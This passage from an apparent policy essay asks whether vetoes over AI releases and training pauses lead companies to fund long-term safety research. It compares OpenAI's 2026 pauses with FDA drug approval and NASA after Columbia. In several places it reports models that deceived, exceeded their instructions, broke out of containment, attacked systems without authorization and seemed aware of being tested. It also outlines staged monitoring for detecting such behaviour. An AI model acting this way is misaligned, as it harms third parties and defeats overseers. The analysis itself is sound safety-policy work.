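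Milder requirements weaken the original argument, however, because the consequences of failing give a company its reason to fund research in advance. If the company makes those consequences more severe, it has more reason to prepare for the threshold but also more reason to deny having reached it.

### Whether pausing alone would end a company's safety research

Anthropic now argues in its policy that a strict rule for one company could damage safety research directly. If a responsible developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible one would "lose their ability to do safety research". Presumably, a company that fell behind would no longer have the most advanced models to study, and it would lose customers and have less money for compute and researchers. Williams and Freund accept that the underlying problem is real,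 since the overall risk depends on what every developer does.

The argument is much stronger against a veto over training than against a veto over releases. If a committee blocks only the release of a finished model, the company's researchers can still study it. The company loses revenue, but the $400 million cost of a blocked launch in the worked example is less than Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in four days. A single blocked launch would not end the company's research, though repeated blocks over a year might.

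The length of a pause in training also matters. A ten-day pause leaves a company about as close to the frontier as it was before, but a year-long pause could leave it far behind. Methods that its researchers had tested only on old models might then fail on newer ones.

The argument also depends on a company using its position at the frontier to do safety research. Staying ahead gives Anthropic the opportunity to do this research on the best models, but doesn't oblige it to do any. Anyone persuaded by the argument should therefore also want a guarantee that the research will be done. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals at relatively low cost.

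A rule that applied to every developer would remove most of the objection. Christiano never thought voluntary policies could replace regulation, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for stronger laws. Pachocki, whose company competes with Anthropic, is more open to acting before such rules exist. He expects and hopes that it will become common for companies to slow down voluntarily until they share the same safety standards.

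### What a veto holder can judge

Release gates may depend on long-horizon research more than the research depends on them. A committee can block a model because it might be deceptive, but it can't sensibly approve the model until researchers have found a way to check whether it is.

Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit general AI progress. Because the field has no satisfactory theory of generalization, he thinks the ability to check alignment methods is arguably even more important at present than the methods themselves. If he is right, a company that can't monitor its models well will have to slow down, which will give it a strong commercial reason to fund monitoring research.

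The case that release gates lead to research is most convincing when the same work would serve both safety and the release schedule. It is still a forecast, and it assumes that the company won't release a model with less confidence than it should have. It also covers only some of the research. If better monitoring were enough to get models released, managers might see no need to fund work on a theory of generalization.

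More access to existing evidence would not solve the problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from it as open to several plausible interpretations. The evaluators had seen this evidence, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret it. A veto holder with complete access to the company's files could have been just as unsure.

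The difficulty may get worse as AI does more of the research. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments while also being good at deception. A committee would then need methods for checking evidence produced by the kind of system it was judging. Developing these methods is long-horizon research, and the committee will need the results before it gets its first doubtful report.

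A company's incentive to fund long-horizon safety research depends on what happens when nobody knows whether a model is safe. If the company must show that a model is safe before releasing it, any gap in the science could delay the release, so research that fills the gap is worth paying for. If the company can release the model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, the gap doesn't delay the release, and a better test can only hinder it. Two companies with equally cautious committees could therefore have opposite incentives. Anthropic recommends requiring developers to make a strong argument for safety at high levels of capability, but it has not committed to following that recommendation if its competitors don't.

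## What OpenAI's pauses of 2026 did to safety research

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI twice paused training of its most capable models, restricted work on another and withheld one it had been about to launch. If stopping a model shifts resources to safety research, some sign of that shift should appear at OpenAI in those months. The company also published figures on how it used some of its compute, which makes these events the best available test of the claim. The test is still rough, because only one of the four decisions was about a release and the most precise figures cover a single week.

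### The sequence

OpenAI made each decision after finding its models acting outside their instructions, getting past security barriers, or showing that they might be able to. On July 20 it shut down the service that ran code for its models during training, then restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Other research continued, and stopped jobs resumed one by one as each met the new security rules.

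On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity ability in Astra. It said it would slow Astra's development and pause any internal activity that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). From then on, staff could run Astra only in higher-security computing environments. OpenAI kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, and some smaller experimental runs for longer. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity features, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported two days earlier.

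The second training pause ran from September 20 to October 1 and also covered tests of the most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dated the decision to September 25, so the public apparently heard about the pause five days after it began. OpenAI said that it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

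On September 28, during that pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

### Who made the decisions

The August limits followed from the Preparedness Framework's rule for models at the Critical level (Fortune, 2026), though staff still had to decide whether Astra's test results were close enough to that level for the rule to apply. OpenAI has not named the people who decided on the July and September pauses. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, made the statement about GPT-6.1 Astra and that the company's own researchers raised the concerns.

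There is no public evidence that the Safety and Security Committee took part in any of the four decisions, although it has the power to halt a release. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its long accounts of August 18 and September 6. The committee may still have been involved privately, as it was in the earlier delays.

OpenAI gave some of its staff a new duty to stop work. Under the monitoring rules it described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. These teams will probably stop far more work than any board committee does, but pausing an activity gives them no say over how the compute is used afterwards.

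The effects of the pauses are hard to separate from the effects of the incidents that led to them, because OpenAI apparently paused its own work. Executives alarmed enough to stop a training run might have moved people into safety work even without a pause. Sam Altman cited several models' "various degrees of misalignment" and faster progress than expected as reasons for the August slowdown, according to The Deep View, a newsletter that summarized his interview with TIME.

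Anthropic's example, though only a partial comparison, suggests that a company can move a lot of staff into urgent safety work without stopping anything. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April, three months before OpenAI's first pause. In August it still insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

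### GPT-6.1 Astra and the reaction to it

Of the four decisions, only withholding GPT-6.1 Astra resembled the use of a launch veto. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But it did poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

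News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or delayed it, and both descriptions are partly right. The company dropped that version but said it would keep using the same base model (the underlying network, before the further training that shapes its behaviour) for later versions of GPT-6. By November 18, about seven weeks after the decision, OpenAI had rated the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, according to a headline in EconoTimes.

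Seven weeks is too short for much basic research. OpenAI probably dealt with the model's faults using methods it already had, such as more training against deception and better tests. A manager might therefore conclude that a failed safety review delays a release by a few weeks and that the remedy is more short-term safety work. A failure that lasted a year because nobody knew how to fix it would be a much better argument for funding long-term research.

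The best-developed criticism came from Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, published the next day. Jackson credited OpenAI for the decision but worried that a private company was making it, apparently alone. Some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had to give up a launch on the eve of its annual developer conference. A company under such pressure might decide differently next time, and its competitors might have released the model. Jackson wanted governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

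Giving a regulator the power to block releases would make the decision more independent, but blocking a release wouldn't require the company to study why its models deceive people. The company's own refusal to release didn't require that either.

Jackson also pointed to the UK AI Security Institute's September 28 report on GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI did release. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorized attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often appeared aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI had spent much of the summer strengthening the model's safeguards, which may well have reduced the danger to customers. But the underlying behaviour remained, and better containment alone will not explain why it occurs.

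### Where the compute went

*Research acceleration*, published on September 6, plots how many GPUs OpenAI's reinforcement learning jobs were using, by class of model. After the July 20 shutdown, the total fell sharply while teams rebuilt their jobs for the new environment. Under the August limits, the allocation to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2% in the week after August 7, but the allocation to other classes rose 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

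OpenAI's text does not give the sizes of the two groups, but they follow from the percentages. A 17.2% rise can offset 85% of a 59.2% fall only if the group that grew was about 2.9 times as large to begin with (0.85 × 59.2 ÷ 17.2). For every 100 GPUs in these jobs before the limits, then, the changes were roughly these:

| Class of model | Before August 7 | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
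| Astra-class | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other classes | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

About 13 GPUs in every 100 moved to other models, and only about two left these jobs altogether. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* called this a measurement of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI imposed the August limits to keep a dangerous model in a secure place, and the limits could do that even if total compute never changed. But the figures are evidence against the assumption that compute taken from a restricted model goes to safety researchers.

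They don't show that it went elsewhere, either, because the chart sorts jobs by model and not by purpose. The chart would look the same whether alignment researchers used all 13 GPUs to study dishonesty in smaller models or product teams used them to prepare GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI launched in late September.

The 59.2% fall in compute for Astra, the most dangerous model, is just as ambiguous, because it was not an equal cut in work on making the model more powerful. OpenAI noted that most of the Astra compute in the chart between July 20 and August 6 went to testing safety and security improvements. If that was still true just before the limits, these tests were using more than 12.7 of Astra's 25.5 GPUs. Only 10.4 remained a week later, so at least two GPUs' worth of safety testing must have stopped or moved to other models, even if every other Astra job stopped first. The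 tests may have been finished.

The chart also covers only reinforcement learning. Researchers who study a model's internals may never start a reinforcement learning job, so their compute could have doubled or dropped to zero that week without changing the figures.

OpenAI's interpretation was that compute "remains valuable and flexible" when new controls arrive, and that its research organization will naturally find other uses for it. It had anecdotal reports of researchers doing so. It added that discussions about the pace of AI should consider how best to use restricted compute. But it did not announce a rule for freed compute, such as reserving it for safety research, so managers could divide it as they would any other compute.

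Customers were soon competing for compute too. By September 11, eight days after GPT-6 Astra's release, demand was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Without a firm commitment, safety researchers would have had difficulty keeping in September any compute they had gained in August.

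### What safety researchers gained and lost

Altman's account is the most direct evidence that safety research gained from the pauses. He told TIME that the slowdown had redirected a significant amount of compute and a significant number of researchers to alignment research and monitoring systems. TIME's summary of the article, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), also described a shift of resources towards safety. Altman was in a position to know, but he had an obvious interest in making the pause sound productive, and "significant" could mean 3% of the research staff or 30%. It is also unclear how much went to alignment research and how much to monitoring.

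OpenAI also moved safety and alignment jobs to the new high-security environments first. This could matter a great deal to researchers who needed Astra, which was available only there. If the environments had room for ten jobs in the first week and forty teams were waiting, the alignment teams could work while the others waited. But this priority set the order in which jobs restarted after a stoppage that had also affected safety researchers, and it would stop mattering once every job had moved.

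On August 18, eleven days after the limits on Astra, OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra jobs were still paused, but it did not say what they were for. Since safety jobs had priority, most of the paused jobs were probably for other research, though some safety experiments may have been difficult to move.

The July restrictions must have interrupted some safety research directly. OpenAI had stopped running its most capable models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Researchers studying why agents exceed their instructions need to watch agents use tools, so their experiments were among the most likely to stop. The September pause covered evaluation as well as training, and many alignment experiments are a form of evaluation.

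Blocking a release would have left researchers free to study the model, but these pauses shut down the systems they would have used. OpenAI had good reason to shut them down after its agents had broken out. Still, the pauses most useful for containing a model were also the most likely to delay research on it.

OpenAI said that meeting the new security rules also required substantial engineering work and caused great cost and delay to its frontier research. It did not say that safety research was spared.

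### The cost of monitoring

OpenAI said its expanded monitoring required extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varied substantially between jobs. Inference means running a model to produce output rather than training it, so the overhead is a much smaller share of the company's total compute.

The monitoring works in stages. Small detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word. If a detector flags something suspicious, more powerful AI investigators use more compute to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. They look for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

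Monitoring is part of running the models. Suppose OpenAI uses 40 units of compute a week on monitored inference, and the monitors use 8 of them. If the company doubles its use of the models, the monitors will use 16, and "safety compute" will double without any new experiments. During a pause, monitored inference might fall to 10 units and the monitors' share to 2, so "safety compute" would fall while the company was being unusually cautious.

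The figure happens to match the 20% in OpenAI's 2023 pledge, but no researcher can redirect monitoring compute to a question of their own.

Monitoring can still help research. Its logs may contain examples of misbehaviour that nobody would have thought to test for, and its detectors already apply research on models' internals. But someone needs time to analyse the logs, and OpenAI's 20% does not cover that time.

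### Mostly work for the next model

Most of the safety work that OpenAI described during the pauses was short-term. Its engineers isolated risky jobs from the internet, removed vulnerable shared services and had models attack the new barriers to find weaknesses. Its alignment staff improved the reward models, which score a model's behaviour during training, so that they would better detect and discourage unsafe actions. The staff also trained models to report their own actions more honestly. All of this was for Astra or models that would soon follow it, and the work on GPT-6.1 Astra's faults was meant for the next versions of GPT-6.

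That was a sensible choice in an emergency, because a company whose agents are getting into other organizations' computers should fix its security before it funds work on a theory of generalization.

Some of the work may have been longer-term. While the largest training run was on hold, OpenAI trained and tested smaller models to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. These experiments could reveal how misbehaviour develops as training continues, which would be useful for many later models. The "alignment research" Altman mentioned may also have included some long-term projects. OpenAI said in August that it was continuing to "invest aggressively" in such research, but it gave no amount.

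The pauses were too short to show much more than this. The two training pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days. A product researcher who joined an alignment team for either pause would barely have had time to learn the team's methods before returning to the next training run.

The pauses could still affect long-term research by changing what managers expect. OpenAI has said publicly that it expects more pauses, and a research director could cite that to argue for work that would make them rarer. The company acknowledged in August that keeping its safeguards ahead of its models would take sustained investment in security, monitoring and alignment. Only later budgets will show whether this leads to funding for long-term problems.

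Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He was talking about safety in general, but the same applies to research funding, since it is hard for a manager to plan a long project around the chance that executives will be worried again in a few years.

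### Figures that would settle the question

On the public evidence, the pauses probably increased safety work at OpenAI for a while, and most of the increase was probably short-horizon. A few figures could confirm or overturn that judgement:

- Compute by purpose for each week from June to December 2026, with work on current and next models separated from research on later ones. This should include jobs outside reinforcement learning.
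- The number of researchers who moved to alignment research, the number who moved to monitoring or security, and how many were still there at the end of the year.
- The number of safety experiments that each pause stopped, and how long each one waited to restart.
- The budget for long-horizon safety research in 2027, compared with the plan that OpenAI had before July 20.

The end-of-year numbers matter most. If long-horizon research had 4% of research compute in June, 9% in August and 4% again in December, the pauses only gave it more compute temporarily. If it still had 8% in December and the new researchers had stayed, that would be the first good evidence that stopping models protects long-horizon research.

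OpenAI could easily produce at least some of these figures. It reported that most of Astra's compute between July 20 and August 6 went to testing safety and security improvements, so it must already have sorted those jobs by purpose. It has not published the same breakdown for the other models, which received most of the compute that Astra lost.

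## Evidence from drug approval and space flight

OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks, too short to show how the power to stop a release affects research over many years. Drug approval and space flight have much longer records. American drug companies pay for the research that approval requires, but they favor projects with quick results. The Food and Drug Administration, which approves their drugs, let much of its own science decline. After the Columbia shuttle accident, investigators concluded that a safety authority at NASA needed its own money as well as the power to say no.

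### Approval as a reason to pay for research

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. Under a 1938 law, a company had to notify the FDA before selling a new drug, but it could go ahead if the agency did not object in time. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress began requiring companies to wait for approval and to show that their drugs are both safe and effective. A drug stays off the market if nobody knows whether it works, so the company has a strong reason to find out.

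Companies usually find this out through clinical trials, many of which they pay for. *Drugs, cancer and end-of-life care* (2015) describes industry as the main funder of randomized cancer trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. An analysis cited in *Analysis of the characteristics and the degree of pragmatism* (2023) found that companies had wholly or partly funded about 90% of the trials it examined, which tested drug treatments for common cancers and appeared in major journals.

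This fits most of the five-premise argument that release gates lead companies to fund research. But a clinical trial studies one product that a company hopes to sell. Even a ten-year trial is closer to testing a model before release than to studying how models form their aims. Approval also doesn't require a company to test the most useful drug. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* (2022) found that industry funded 75% of the trials it surveyed and that two-thirds of all the trials involved palliative treatment, for patients whom doctors do not expect to cure.

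### How the wait for results tilts cancer research

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examined whether companies avoid drugs that take a long time to reach the market. This is hard to study because nobody can observe the projects that companies never started. It is easier with cancer because doctors classify patients by where the cancer began and how far it has spread, so the economists could count the trials for every kind of patient, including those companies had largely ignored. They matched a government registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records, which gave them 201 groups of patients.

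The study used each patient group's five-year survival rate as a proxy for how long a trial would take. The FDA usually wants evidence that a cancer drug helps people live longer, which a trial can show much sooner when most patients die within a year than when most live for a decade. One trial for patients with prostate cancer that had spread followed them for a median of 13 months and took three years in all. Another, for patients whose prostate cancer had not spread, followed them for nine years and took 18 years in all. A biotechnology company paid for the short trial, and the government's National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

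| Patients or aim | Five-year survival | Trials, 1973–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has returned after treatment | Poor (no exact figure) | 17,700 |
| Cancer that has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,900 |
| Cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,400 |
| Cancer that has not spread | About 70% | 6,100 |
| Preventing cancer | Not applicable | About 500 |

Across the 201 groups, each 10-point increase in the survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. The pattern remained when the economists adjusted for the number of patients and the years of life lost to each cancer.

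Budish and colleagues checked whether early cancers have fewer trials simply because they offer fewer promising ideas to test. They looked at leukemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA accepts surrogate endpoints (earlier measures of success, such as blood cell counts). A trial that uses one doesn't have to wait to see how long patients live. Among these blood cancers, patients with better survival did not have fewer trials. Blood cancers also had about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. They had no such advantage among patients with the worst survival, for whom a surrogate endpoint saves little time. If blood cancers were just easier to study, they should have had more trials for those patients too.

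The economists estimated that each year of waiting changes research investment by 7% to 23%. If every extra year cut investment by that much, a project that took four years longer would attract 25% to 65% less (1 − 0.93⁴ and 1 − 0.77⁴).

Anyone would rather have a cure sooner, so some tilt towards quick results is sensible, which makes the comparison with public funders important. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the survival rate, there were 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Public funders also paid for essentially all of the trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor. The FDA has approved six drugs to prevent cancer, and all of them relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials. The comparison is weakened by gaps in the registry, which named a sponsor for only about half of its trials, and public sponsors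 may have been more likely to be named.

Budish and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Companies may discount the future more steeply than society should, and a patent lasts 20 years from filing, so a long trial leaves a company less time to sell its drug without competition. They could not tell from the data which mattered more. AI companies share the impatience, but patents probably play little part in their decisions about safety research. If patents account for most of the gap among drug companies, the study is weaker evidence about AI. However, a company that publishes an alignment method may have no period of exclusive benefit, which is worse than having five years left on a drug patent.

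The evidence from blood cancers suggests that better early measures could draw companies into slower research. For AI, an early measure might be an experiment on today's models that reliably predicts whether a safety method will work on much more capable ones. But a bad early measure would draw money into work that does not help. For example, a drug can lower the blood protein that doctors use to track prostate cancer but not help patients live longer. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2017) points out that researchers need many trials to validate an early measure, which takes up some of the time the measure was supposed to save. Validating one for AI would itself be long-horizon safety research.

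### User fees and the FDA's other work

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and spend them on reviewing new drugs. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the effects in *Food and Drug Administration* (2002). It reported that the median time to approve a standard drug had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, but the rest of the agency did less well.

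| | 1992 | 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewing drugs and biological products | 1,277 | 2,346 | +84% |
| Staff on all other work | 7,736 | 6,571 | −15% |
| Other work's share of spending | 83% | 71% | −12 points |

The fee law contributed to this because it let the FDA collect fees only if the agency kept spending at least as much of its ordinary budget on drug reviews as it had in 1992, adjusted for inflation. Without the fees, it would have had to lay off reviewers. Officials couldn't tell exactly how much they had spent until the year was over, so they spent extra to be safe, usually 3% to 10% more than the law required but 23% more in 1996. Congress also didn't fund about $250 million in staff pay rises between 1994 and 2001, so the FDA cut staff in other programs to cover them.

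Drug reviews therefore had nearly the guarantee that long-horizon AI safety research lacks. The law set an amount to be spent on them, adjusted it every year and attached a severe penalty to falling short. This worked well for the reviews, but the agency covered the shortfall with money from programs that had no guarantee. One of these was the National Center for Toxicological Research, the FDA's laboratory in Arkansas, which develops better ways to test whether products are harmful. The law did not allow the agency to spend the fees there. Some reviewers also skipped training to meet their deadlines.

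GAO's figures are only indirect evidence about research. Most of the "other work" was regulating food and medical devices, and spending on other work rose from $606 million to $782 million even as its staff shrank.

### The Science Board's warning

More direct evidence came from a subcommittee of the FDA's Science Board, a panel of outside advisers. The commissioner had asked it to assess whether the agency's science could support its decisions. Its report, *FDA Science and Mission at Risk* (2007), concluded that the scientific base had eroded. Drug discovery had moved on to genes and molecules, while the FDA's evaluation methods had barely changed in half a century. The subcommittee found serious weaknesses throughout the agency, with the "possible exception" of some drug and device reviews funded by industry fees.

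The agency's drug center had $15 million for all of its own research, or about half a cent for every $100 of the $275 billion that Americans spent on the drugs it regulated.

Throughout this decline, no company could legally sell a new drug without the FDA's approval. This was one of the strongest launch vetoes in the world, but it did not bring in money for science. Congress deserves much of the blame. Over two decades, it passed more than 120 laws that added to the FDA's duties but paid for only 646 more employees. The agency also had some choice, since it spent more on drug reviews than the law required. Earlier reviews of the FDA had raised many of the same concerns as the panel, which had reason to describe the problem starkly because it was asking for a bigger budget.

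Weak science also made the FDA's veto less useful. The FDA Science Board warned that poorly trained scientists tend to avoid risk, so they decide slowly, wrongly or not at all. An AI safety committee without good research to rely on could easily do the same.

### Recovery and new cuts

Eight years after the warning, the FDA Science Board's *Mission Possible* (2015) called the response "extensive, transformative, and laudable". The FDA had appointed a chief scientist, built a system to monitor the safety of drugs already on sale, and received more money from both Congress and industry. But much of its toxicology still relied on decades-old methods. In 2016 Congress authorized another $500 million over nine years ending in 2025, mainly to speed up the development and review of medical products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget*.

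The Trump administration laid off many FDA employees the same year. Martin Makary, then the commissioner, said the layoffs involved nearly 1,900 people but no scientific reviewers or inspectors, as RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported. The toxicology laboratory lost about 75 people to layoffs and resignations, according to Arkansas Business' *Federal Layoffs Hit Arkansas FDA Lab, Leaving Research In Limbo*. A commentary in Arkansas Business put the loss at roughly a quarter of the laboratory's staff. Once again, managers cut staff who develop testing methods while trying to protect those who decide on products.

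Reviewers left the FDA even though they were protected from layoffs. The agency's workforce was 21.6% smaller in February 2026 than in September 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science*. In *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, Bilodeau (2026) reported in November that the agency was still rebuilding its drug divisions.

Fees provided $3.5 billion of the FDA's $7.2 billion budget in 2025, according to Reuters. The administration's 2027 budget would cut the funding that doesn't come from fees, according to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s FY 2027 Budget Proposes Non-User Fee Funding Cuts*. The fees are meant for services that "directly benefit" the companies that pay them, according to slides from FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. A company with a drug under review this year gains little from a better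 toxicity test in 2036, so the cut would make this kind of general research harder to fund.

User fees can pay for research if the parties agree to it. Citeline's *US FDA’s PDUFA VIII Ideas Could Include Creating Regulatory Science Research Program* reports that fees already support research on how to evaluate generic drugs and biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines), and that the head of the FDA's drug center wanted a similar program for new prescription drugs. But Congress has to renew the prescription drug fees every five years, so a research program that depended on them could lose its funding at each renewal. The current term ends in September 2027, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.

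### Why the Columbia board joined power and money

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow foam to come off, but it had done so on many earlier flights. Those flights had landed safely, and managers came to see foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece broke off the same part of the tank. NASA then launched two more shuttles, the second of which was Columbia, without fixing the cause.

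In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the accident to NASA's organization as well as to the foam that struck the shuttle's wing. Shuttle program managers were responsible for cost and schedule and could also waive technical requirements. The program had more than 3,000 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. Over a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in the previous ten years.

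NASA's safety staff attended the important meetings and could object. But they depended on the shuttle program for money and could not do detailed analyses of their own, so they could either accept the program's conclusions or argue against people who had more data and more engineers.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage from the foam with a computer model called Crater, which NASA normally used for small debris such as bits of ice. The piece of foam was hundreds of times larger than the samples NASA had used to calibrate the model. After the accident, investigators fired a similar piece at a wing panel, and it made a hole about 16 inches across. NASA could have run this test years earlier. Without it, a safety officer who wanted to stop the flights would have had little evidence that the foam was dangerous.

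The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, analyse hazards, and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority could grant a waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the program's costs or schedule.

The board combined control over waivers with independent funding because neither would have been enough alone. An authority that controlled waivers but depended on the program for money and analysis would have judged each request on the program's own figures. If it had funding but no control over waivers, its engineers could have tested the foam and written an alarming report, and managers could have launched anyway. The board pointed to the US Navy's submarine programs, where technical experts outside the project's management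 are in charge of the safety requirements.

Most of this money would have gone to analysing a vehicle that was already flying. The recommendation therefore strongly supports giving veto holders their own analysts, but it supports funding research on distant problems much more weakly. The foam test falls between the two, because no single launch depended on it but it would have helped with every launch that followed.

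### What NASA built and later changed

In 2003, NASA opened an Engineering and Safety Center, funded by headquarters, to run independent tests and analyses for any NASA program. NASA then made its chief engineer the independent technical authority. The chief engineer gave "warrants" to specialists, who controlled the standards in their fields and did not report to program managers.

Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, replaced the short-lived warrant system with one that ran through the agency's field centers, such as the Johnson Space Center in Houston. The center directors and the chief engineers assigned to each program held the technical authority. This kept the authority close to the engineers who knew the hardware, but the centers depended on the programs for much of their work.

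NASA still pays its technical authorities from outside the programs they oversee, but they have less power than the board proposed. Under NASA's management rules, a dispute between a technical authority and a program manager goes to their superiors. After telling those superiors, the manager may proceed at risk while they decide.

At the review before a 2006 launch of the shuttle Discovery, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended waiting until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on the fuel tank. Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station. Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely, but this does not prove that he was right, since shuttles had also shed foam and landed safely before Columbia was lost.

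The Engineering and Safety Center was still operating two decades later, so at NASA independent funding for analysis lasted longer than the strong form of the veto. Administrators may find a laboratory easier to accept than a veto because headquarters can keep paying for it without giving up any control over launches. However, much of the center's work has been on problems with current missions, so its survival does not prove that long-term research was protected.

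### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

The FDA is a public body, and its rules apply to every company that wants to sell a drug in the United States. A drug company can't dismiss the reviewers or rewrite the standard, so it can start a ten-year trial with reasonable confidence that approval will still require such a trial when it ends. A manager at an AI company has much less reason to expect the company's own release gate to last that long. An internal gate will therefore probably produce less research than the example of drug approval suggests.

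NASA's technical authority is a closer match for an AI company's committee, since it belonged to the organization it was supposed to restrain. It kept its original form for only a year or two. But NASA had no competitor about to launch a rival shuttle and flew only a few missions a year, so an AI company's committee is likely to face more pressure and have less time.

AI also has no settled equivalent of a clinical trial, an accepted experiment that could show a highly capable model is safe. Drug companies and regulators agree on the basic method, which is to give some patients the drug, give others a different treatment or a placebo, and compare outcomes. They can usually agree on the measure of success before the trial begins. A model, unlike a tumour, might behave better because it is being tested, and GPT-6 Astra often appeared aware that it was in a simulation when the UK AI Security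 Institute tested it. The most serious failures may also appear only when a model has real opportunities that testers would consider too dangerous to give it.

A drug company that knows what evidence the FDA wants can calculate the cost of the research and the value of approval. An AI company can't do that for a test that doesn't exist, and its committee may settle for whatever evidence is available. A drug can also stay on sale for decades after a long trial, whereas an AI company would probably replace a model several times before a four-year study of it ended.

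Methods that work on several generations of models would be worth more than the results for any one model. In that respect, long-term safety research could be a better investment for an AI company than a long trial is for a drug company, because most of a trial's findings apply to a single drug. This advantage disappears if the methods fail on later models.

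## Ways to tie research funding to release decisions

The power to block a release rarely brings funding for long-term safety research, so anyone who wants both has to connect them. A company could give whoever holds the veto a research budget, reserve the compute freed by a pause for this research, or promise to do the research once its models reach a certain level of ability. It could also commit a minimum share of its resources or give the money to an outside party. Anthropic has tried tying research to a capability threshold, but by the time it announced that it had met the threshold, most of the research was finished or no longer had a public target.

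### A research budget for the veto holder

Suppose OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had 2% of the company's research compute and money for 40 researchers, who reported to it rather than to the executives whose launches it reviews. The committee could then order a study of how models recognize that they are being tested, and use the results to judge a model two years later. The nearest precedent is NASA's Engineering and Safety Center, which headquarters funds separately from the programs it examines.

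Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer still oversees the policy's resources, but this gives the officer less power than owning a budget would. If the chief executive decided that three researchers were enough for a project, the officer could object but would have no money to hire a fourth.

A company could get around this design by cutting its own alignment team as the committee's team grew. If the committee hired 40 researchers and the company moved 40 of its own to product work, the total number of alignment researchers would stay the same. The agreement would need a minimum for the whole company as well. The committee might also spend its whole budget on testing the next model, since there would always be another launch. A rule reserving half the budget for projects longer than two years would limit that.

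Two percent of research compute is a small share, but the arrangement could bias the committee's judgement. After funding one method of detecting deception for three years, its members might be slow to admit that it doesn't work, or might insist that every launch use it. Outside scientists could review the research to reduce this risk.

### Compute freed by a pause

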